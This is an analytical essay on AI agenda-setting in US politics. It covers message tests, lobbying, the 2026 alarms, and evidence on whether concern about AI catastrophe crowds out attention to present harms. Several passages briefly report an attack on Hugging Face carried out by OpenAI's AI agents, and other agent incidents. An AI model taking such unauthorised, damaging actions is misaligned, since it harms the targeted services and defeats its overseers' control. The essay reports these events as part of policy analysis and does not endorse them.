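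*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined Google searches over the same years. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after each case, most of all after Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose with the news about Raine. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement by prominent scientists and executives, but that peak was tiny by comparison. Search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and searching for a topic doesn't mean someone wants a law about it.

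The chatbot cases resemble that of Elliston Berry, whose experience led to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Each involved a named child, parents willing to speak in public and a harm that members of both parties already wanted to prevent. Congress could also borrow from years of bills on children and social media. A single case with these features can do more to get a risk onto the agenda than a lot of general coverage.

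### Testing messages about extinction and jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran an experiment in October 2025, showing 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asking which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

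Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw every message about three times in total. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly and shows how strongly they prefer one message to another.

Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. The messages on children were also the most consistent, as all three did well. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth.

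Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to things that could happen to them. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether these tendencies made people dislike the messages about AI.

The researchers have an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they open their paper by arguing that somebody must mobilise the public to demand action on AI. They believe the danger of extinction is real, but their strategy is to campaign on jobs and children in the hope that the resulting laws will reduce catastrophic risks too. The test supports that strategy, which they also base on their own earlier polling. On the other hand, because they fear extinction, they had little reason to want warnings about it to come last.

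The test also ranks messages only against one another, so it can't show whether even the best would get anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw this as a reason for political action, and thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down the average, as happened with mental health, whose score rose to about zero once the researchers removed a single message. The test did not measure whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

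Laws on familiar harms could plausibly extend to larger ones. A rule that companies must test a chatbot before release, or let independent auditors examine it, could apply to dangerous capabilities as well as to children's safety. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns on familiar harms may instead end in narrow measures such as age limits. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is also narrow, since it sets up no testing or auditing that officials could use for other risks.

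### Briefings, fellows and open letters

Groups concerned with catastrophic risks often go to officials directly. The campaign group ControlAI states in *Superintelligent AI* that it aims to prohibit the development of AI far more capable than people. One of its methods is to brief legislators in person. A briefing doesn't need a committee chair's permission, and legislators can ask naive questions without an audience.

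Sympathetic legislators can also arrange briefings for their colleagues. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders had invited senators of both parties to hear three speakers on 16 September: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher. Cotra had been one of the outside investigators of that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Senators could therefore question someone who had examined the evidence and did not work for OpenAI. But all three speakers were worried about advanced AI, and because the session was private, nobody outside the room could offer another view.

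Some funders pay for staff in government offices. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was supporting AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that a funder with strong views on catastrophic risks could draw Congress's attention away from present harms. Horizon denied steering its fellows.

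A fellow is a clear example of the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, because an office that wants to work on AI gets extra staff time at no cost. The critics' complaint is therefore plausible, but it is hard to test. Offices that ask for an AI fellow were probably already interested in AI, so comparing them with other offices would exaggerate the fellows' effect. Fellowships are at least easier to see than private meetings, because the fellow's name and funder are known.

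Open letters cost less and show officials how broad a coalition is. On 16 September 2026 a large group of organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, in a letter that ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published. Signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on catastrophic risks, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for three things:

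- binding safety standards set by government and not by companies
- compulsory, independent evaluation of advanced models
- a federal minimum that states could exceed

The letter also listed safety rules for children's chatbots among several further measures that deserved attention. It ranked catastrophic risks first, and its signatories included groups known for consumer and family issues. The Senate bill then under discussion went against the letter's third request because the draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

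### The alarms of 2026

Three developments in 2026 fit the definition of a focusing event, and officials responded to each differently. The first was the hacking ability of the newest models, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Congressional staff received classified briefings in April, 35 members of Congress signed a letter in May, and in June President Trump ordered agencies to strengthen the government's cyber defences. Hacking had an advantage over other AI risks because agencies already existed to deal with it and AI system security was already the most widely covered risk in federal documents. The president could also act through agencies he controlled, without passing a new law or placing any duty on companies.

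The second was the series of AI agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Sanders, Casar and Trahan each called for hearings on the Hugging Face attack, but Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found on 4 September that no committee was preparing one. A congressional staffer told Irwin that the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign. Congress also had to deal with a large budget bill, a war with Iran and several ethics scandals. Irwin's account is close to what Jones and Baumgartner would predict.

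The third came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, gave up his shares, and warned publicly that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Two colleagues still at the company backed him. Common Dreams reported that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

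Coxon's resignation did this when a real attack had not, even though he disclosed no new incident. But Congress was returning to work, and the story centred on one person and one sentence, which he had given up money to say. The earlier incidents may also have prepared members to believe him. Messages about extinction did badly in the 2025 message test, but that test did not vary the speaker and took place before AI agents had attacked anyone.

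The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### What followed the warnings

Members attached a variety of proposals to the alarm.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Progress by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
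| A federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | No vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | No vote |
| A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No vote |
| A kill switch bill in the Senate | Kennedy (R) | Announced, with no timetable for a vote |
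| A duty of care for AI developers | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks at a standstill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Blocked by one objection |

At least the first four proposals were older than Coxon's warning. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs a year earlier, and Sanders and Casar had announced theirs the week before. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Solender describes the warnings as reviving existing bills, as Kingdon's theory predicts. Some members also attached less closely related causes to the warnings. For example, two House members founded a caucus for small AI businesses that same week, with a federal framework for AI as one of its aims.

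The Senate talks were the most serious effort because they involved the Republican leader, John Thune, as well as Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. People close to the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely prompted them (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). The senators considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to urge them to pass safety legislation.

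By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day, Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block, and Cruz blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

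Baumgartner and Jones observed that a cause that gets nowhere in one venue can sometimes find another. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack and sent Altman 16 questions. He then held a hearing on 30 September in the subcommittee he chaired, which covered disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The Commerce Committee was the more obvious place, but one critic had complained earlier that month that it had no AI hearings scheduled for four months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had once forecast AI progress for OpenAI, describes appearing at Hawley's hearing in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). He told senators that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack, and that companies that automated their research would run groups hundreds of times larger.

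The other was the White House accord of 29 September. Trump had dismissed the danger only 15 days earlier, so the pressure probably had some effect on him. The companies made voluntary promises, while the members of Congress who wanted compulsory rules did not get a vote on them.

Each event's contribution is hard to judge, because the last two were only weeks apart and people cited whichever suited them. When Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote, they wrote about swarms of rogue agents. The coalition's letter to Senate leaders cited both the agents and the whistleblowers. Coxon had no influence on California's new safety laws, which provide for independent assessment of frontier models and a register of AI auditors, because the legislature finished its session in August.

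Congress's inaction was partly due to a shortage of time. The House had four working days left before the election when the panic began, and few legislatures could write a good AI law that quickly. But Speaker Johnson also objected on substance, saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation.

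Changing who controls hearings may do more to get a risk onto the agenda than another warning. House Democrats had been planning a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won a majority, which they did in November. Such a committee could hold the hearings that Casar could only request. Some members disliked the idea because it might take subjects away from their own committees. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it so that other committees' staff would not have to learn about AI. That is a good reason to have a specialist committee, but one chair could end up deciding which AI risks get a hearing. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a committee of both chambers, focused on AI systems that carry out AI research. By December the main bills were still in committee, and members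 were talking about what the new Congress would do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Data centres

Johnson planned a House vote on a bill about data centres in the same week that he showed no sign of taking up AI safety. The House therefore had time for one AI subject. Irwin had noticed the same difference outside Congress, where people in AI safety worried about Hugging Face while the rest of the country argued about data centres.

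Local voters made data centers an issue by objecting to power bills, water use and pollution. Their campaigns didn't need the support of a congressional chair, and in November they won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In many places residents can put a question on the ballot themselves by collecting enough signatures, and the result is binding. Voters also have a simple remedy for data centers, since a town can refuse permission for a building, whereas no town can vote on how OpenAI monitors its agents.

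Data centres also have the features that made messages about jobs and children successful. People can see the building and read the electricity bill, and those who live nearby have a reason to organise. The industry's usual argument that rules will help China is less persuasive to someone who objects to a particular site, since the company could build elsewhere.

The data centre votes are an unreliable measure of opinion on AI in general. Some voters would have opposed a warehouse or a power station on the same land, and others may have used the only AI question on their ballot to express a wider dislike of AI. Polls suggest that this wider dislike exists. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December, more than half of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91 per cent wanted the country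 to set safety guardrails. But legislators can learn little from support for guardrails about which risk to deal with first, while a town council can act directly on a vote against a data centre.

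## Does attention to one AI risk reduce attention to others?

Since 2023, people have argued over whether talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Critics say officials who worry about extinction have less time for discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Others reply that alarm about one risk makes people take other risks more seriously. The dispute is about crowding out, a fall in attention to one risk caused by a rise in attention to another.

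"Attention" can mean how worried individuals are, what the news covers, how lawmakers use their time, or where money and staff go. A person can worry about several risks at once, but a committee with one free morning can hold only one hearing. The best evidence so far is about individuals' worries, so it can't show whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others in a legislature.

### The distraction claim

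The best-known version of the claim that attention to one AI risk reduces attention to others is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It appeared four weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which brings investment to AI companies and weakens calls to regulate them, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Such talk could displace other subjects even if everyone involved were sincere, so whether companies encourage it on purpose is a separate question.

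In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on AI, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and narrow technical ideas of safety. They say this drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and the use of labour and natural resources. The review is good evidence that these harms exist and that academics study them, but it is not evidence that officials' attention shifted away from them, because the team did not measure that attention before and after the warnings of 2023.

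A committee of the British House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from near-term risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The academics' list was quite different, so people who agree that catastrophe is a distraction may disagree about which risks it draws attention from.

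The most careful account of how distraction could happen came from the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so attention tends to gather on one subject. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and it would also explain how a fairly small number of alarmed experts could shift a lot of attention.

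### Replies to the claim

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. Price's main argument is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. On this view, dismissing the warnings required far more expertise than the editors had.

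Price's argument is about how people should divide their attention, and it leaves open whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to anything else. Someone could accept that it does and still think the result is right. The word "distraction" combines a factual claim that attention moved with a judgement that it should not have.

Others reply that concern about AI's present harms and concern about extinction reinforce each other. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that people concerned with present harms and people concerned with uncontrollable AI support many of the same policies and distrust companies' promises. They trace much of the disagreement to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable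 AI is. Someone who thinks it nearly impossible will see any money spent on it as wasted.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to put the distraction argument into explicit premises and test each one. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies turn public debate towards future risks
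- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI

Another premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues dispute all of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also argue that executives were prominent because they already had money and power. And in 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks.

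The paper concedes that some trade-offs are possible. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, which a regulator worried about loss of control might consider a waste of effort. The paper concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. That is a fair description of the evidence, although the claim could still be true. The paper's reconstruction of the argument also leaves out the strongest mechanism, which is Richards's. His argument requires only that attention is limited and that people tend to copy others, so it would hold even if none of the four effects were real. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the conclusion.

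### Theories of limited attention

Sociologists and communication scholars studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", so problems must compete to get in and stay in. Their model also allows for reinforcement, because links between arenas can make a problem grow, as when a news story prompts a hearing that prompts more news.

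Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, took a stricter view, that any new issue gets onto the public agenda by displacing another. Zhu pointed to practical limits. An American network newscast of the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* for about eight. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

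Zhu turned this into an equation for how public concern about an issue changes from one week to the next:

change in *P* = *b* × Σ(*M* × *Q*ᵢ) − *c* × Σ(*N*ᵢ × *P*)

*P* is the percentage of people who named the issue, say a recession, as the country's most important problem in the previous week, and *M* is the amount of news about it that week. *Q*ᵢ and *N*ᵢ are the same figures for a rival issue *i*. The left-hand sum represents people who switch to the recession from other issues because of news about it, and the right-hand sum represents people who switch away because of other news. Suppose there is one rival, *b* and *c* are both 0.01, the recession has 10 stories and is named by 20 per cent of the public, and the rival has 20 stories and is named by 30 per cent. The recession gains 0.01 × 10 × 30 = 3 points and loses 0.01 × 20 × 20 = 4, so the percentage naming it falls by one point.

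Zhu's data covered the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. Some pairs of issues competed, while in others one issue drew people from another without losing any in return. An early version of the test suggested that studies of a single issue overstate the effect of news coverage by 30 to 78 per cent, because they ignore rival issues. However, the measure is biased towards finding competition. When a poll asks for the single most important problem, a person who switches to the Gulf has to drop the recession, even if they are as worried about it as ever.

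Later work has mostly supported the view that issues compete for attention. Winson Peng and Zhu examined about 60 years of American data and found that competition prevailed over cooperation and coexistence, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a notice from CCR, the research centre that Zhu directs.

The theory is harder to apply to AI because it is about issues, and it's not obvious whether AI is one issue or many. If officials treat AI as a single issue, a scare about extinction may move AI up the agenda at the expense of issues such as housing, and may also bring attention to discrimination by algorithms. If they treat each risk as a separate issue, the risks compete with each other for attention. Competition can also happen within one subject. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, online news, blogs and Twitter posts mainly blamed the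 government and the ferry's owner, and researchers found that attention to one displaced attention to the other.

Psychologists have a parallel idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one threat leaves less for others. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer's work in 1991 introduced the idea, and Elke Weber later applied it to climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test. Evensen and colleagues surveyed British people in 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate. Sisco and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate, but attention to the climate did fall. So worry may expand much more easily than the time people spend reading and talking about a subject.

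### Experiments on individual concern

The most direct test of whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to others is a set of three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and each took part in only one experiment. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

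Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

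Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits of AI. Study 1 asked only how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so Study 2 instead asked separately how likely each one was within ten years and how much impact it would have if it happened. Study 3 asked all three questions.

The table shows how much the average rating among people who read the headlines about existential threats differed from the control group's. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 0.05.

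| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
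| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing it. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, and most of the estimated effects on that concern are positive. In Study 3, people in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

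The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which is what the distraction claim predicts. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The figures Hoes and Gilardi report for Study 3 imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The two results are far enough apart that chance may not fully explain the difference. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one statement about each kind of risk, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

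This is strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make Americans less concerned about bias and job losses. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because participants rated each risk separately and could raise one rating without lowering another, while a legislator with room for only one bill must choose. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas the distraction claim concerns months of coverage. Hoes described the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

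The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about AI hype, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence had gone against it both for individuals' opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy, because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work even though they did not want to cooperate.

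### News coverage

Existential risks get too little press coverage to have displaced much reporting on other AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used much the same method as their six-country press study, over the same period, but covered 27 countries. A language model again picked out the articles that reported some negative effect of AI, 16,312 in all. Half of them (50.6 per cent) covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and about a third covered legal and rights-related harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks. Even if each of those had replaced an article about another risk, they would have displaced only about one article in fourteen.

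On a sample that two of the researchers had also labelled, the model put about 15 per cent of the harms into a plainly wrong category. Correcting errors at that rate is unlikely to turn 7 per cent into a dominant share. A more serious limit is that Allaham and colleagues added up nearly three years of coverage, so their totals can't be used to tell whether articles on discrimination became scarcer in May 2023, when the extinction statement was in the news. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article could cover several risks. An article that mentions both extinction and job losses is an example of coexistence.

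Newspaper opinion pages are closer to the arguments that officials read. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three researchers read them and judged that 31 argued mainly about short-term risks (concrete, present problems), 11 about long-term risks (hypothetical or existential ones) and 32 about no risk.

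After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of pieces about short-term risks rose most, and the number about long-term risks rose less. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, while politicians and computer scientists wrote none. The paper's table lists 12 pieces by politicians, of which nine raised no risk and three raised short-term risks, although the paper gives the total as 14.

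In Sweden, then, warnings about extinction don't seem to have displaced discussion of other AI risks, at least on opinion pages. But the numbers are small, and Bruinsma and colleagues could not separate two explanations for the rise in both kinds of piece. Warnings about extinction may have encouraged people to write about bias. Or ChatGPT may have made editors want articles about AI of every kind, in which case the number of pieces about short-term risks might have risen even faster without the warnings.

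### Legislative time

Proponents of the distraction claim worry mostly about governments. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention. The first large test of the claim was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of that month. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called the order quite comprehensive. In Congress, members of both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and privacy between June and November 2023.

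One analyst gathered these examples and several other indicators in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on that collection. The analyst, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe, called each piece of evidence weak on its own. The examples do show that a government can deal with both kinds of risk in one document. They are weaker evidence on whether attention is scarce, because an executive order can be as long as the White House likes and any member of Congress can introduce a bill.

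A legislature's capacity shrinks at each stage. Members can introduce any number of bills, but committees have a limited number of hearing days, leaders have far less time for floor votes, and a president signs only a handful of major laws on any new subject. Zhu described agenda-setting as a filter whose capacity decreases in this way. One AI risk is therefore least likely to crowd out others in counts of introduced bills, which are the easiest for researchers to collect, and most likely to do so in the final weeks before an election, as in September 2026.

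Covering several AI risks in one law or order avoids some of the competition for attention, but a single repeal can then end the provisions on all of them. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he ended both its provisions on bias and its requirement that developers report safety test results.

### Money and staff

The same analyst looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost quadrupling its yearly support. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by computer scientist Timnit Gebru, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a yearly increase of about two-thirds. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million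 for AI in the public interest.

These grants are evidence against the idea that funders abandoned present harms as soon as extinction was in the news. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the amounts awarded in August 2023 may reflect opinions from before the warnings. The two causes also have different donors. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety would reduce spending on bias only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias, which seems unlikely. Bristow and colleagues describe a more plausible complaint, that people worried about catastrophe have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. Congressional offices have a limited number of fellowships, and an office that gets a free adviser on one kind of risk may see no need for an adviser on another.

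The clearest trade-off so far happened inside a government body. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Officials openly chose between subjects for a fixed staff, but warnings of catastrophe may not have caused the choice. Bias had become politically awkward because Britain wanted to keep working with the new American administration, which was attacking "woke AI".

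### The international summits

The meeting that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues criticised was the first in a series of summits. The later ones moved away from catastrophic risks.

| Summit | Official name | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
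| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, planet and progress", with safety as one of seven working groups |

At Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk covered catastrophic risks, and the other covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. This is the best single piece of evidence for the distraction claim at government level. The organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments could best deal with bias and misinformation, while dangers that cross borders needed a new forum. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others.

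By 2025 it was people worried about catastrophic risks who complained that the Paris summit had neglected those risks. Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, partly because it thought the text was too weak on national security. The United States did not sign either, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

If attention to catastrophic risks had been crowding out present harms, present harms should have gained attention when catastrophic risks lost it. That happened only in part. The Paris summit gave more time to work and the environment than Bletchley had, but its most prominent announcements were about investment, including €109 billion for AI projects in France. AI's economic promise seems to have gained more attention than present harms did, and it competes with every kind of risk. Studies that divide attention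 only between present harms and catastrophic risks would miss this competition.

The summits are still a poor test, because there have been only four and each host chose its own theme. France had a promising AI company to promote, India wanted developing countries to benefit from the technology, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. Governments also kept supporting work that began at Bletchley, an international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, with editions published before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

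### How to test for crowding out

People on both sides of this question often cite the same figures. Suppose a legislature produces 100 documents about AI in one year, 50 of them on discrimination, and 300 the next year, 105 of them on discrimination. One side can point out that the share on discrimination fell from 50% to 35%, and the other that the number of documents on it more than doubled.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
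|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on discrimination | 50 | 105 | more than doubled |
| Documents on other AI risks | 50 | 195 | nearly quadrupled |
| All documents | 100 | 300 | tripled |
| Discrimination's share | 50% | 35% | down 15 points |

Attention to discrimination fell as a share of the total, from a half to about a third, but the number of documents on it more than doubled, to 105. Neither change shows whether other risks crowded it out. That depends on how many documents on discrimination there would have been in the second year if the other risks had not grown. If there would have been 150, the other risks crowded out 45 documents. If there would have been 80, they helped to produce 25.

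Shares have another fault, which is that they fall and rise against one another by arithmetic. Suppose *K* issues have shares that always add up to 1. Suppose also that they are equally variable and exchangeable, meaning that every pair is related in the same way. Call the variance of each share *v* and the covariance of each pair *w*. The total never changes, so its variance is zero:

*K* × *v* + *K* × (*K* − 1) × *w* = 0

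Dividing by *K* and rearranging gives *w* = −*v* / (*K* − 1), so the correlation between any two shares is −1 / (*K* − 1). This is −0.25 with five issues and −0.5 with three. With only two, such as present harms and catastrophic risks, it is −1, even if officials chose their subjects at random. A negative correlation between two shares is therefore evidence of a trade-off only if it is clearly more negative than this baseline. The formula applies only when each document has one label. Where a document can count towards several risks, as in the federal data that Hung and colleagues analysed, the percentages need not add up to 100 and the built-in correlation is weaker.

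A better test uses counts and asks whether a rise in one risk comes before a fall in another. One version is a lagged regression:

*H*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *X*ₜ₋₁ + *g* × *H*ₜ₋₁ + *d* × *T*ₜ₋₁ + error

*H*ₜ is the number of hearings on present harms in quarter *t*, and *X*ₜ₋₁ is the number on catastrophic risks in the previous quarter. *H*ₜ₋₁ accounts for the tendency of busy periods to follow busy periods. *T*ₜ₋₁, the number of hearings on all other AI subjects, controls for overall interest in AI. Without it, a general AI boom that increased both kinds of hearing would look like reinforcement. If *T* included hearings on the two risks, holding it constant would mean that each extra hearing on catastrophic risk replaced some other AI hearing, and *b* would no longer measure the effect of adding a hearing on catastrophic risk.

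A negative *b* would suggest that attention to catastrophic risks crowds out attention to present harms, while a positive *b* would suggest reinforcement. If *b* were −0.2, ten extra hearings on catastrophic risks would be followed by two fewer on present harms in the next quarter. A researcher should also estimate the reverse equation, with catastrophic risks as the outcome, because present harms may crowd out catastrophic ones.

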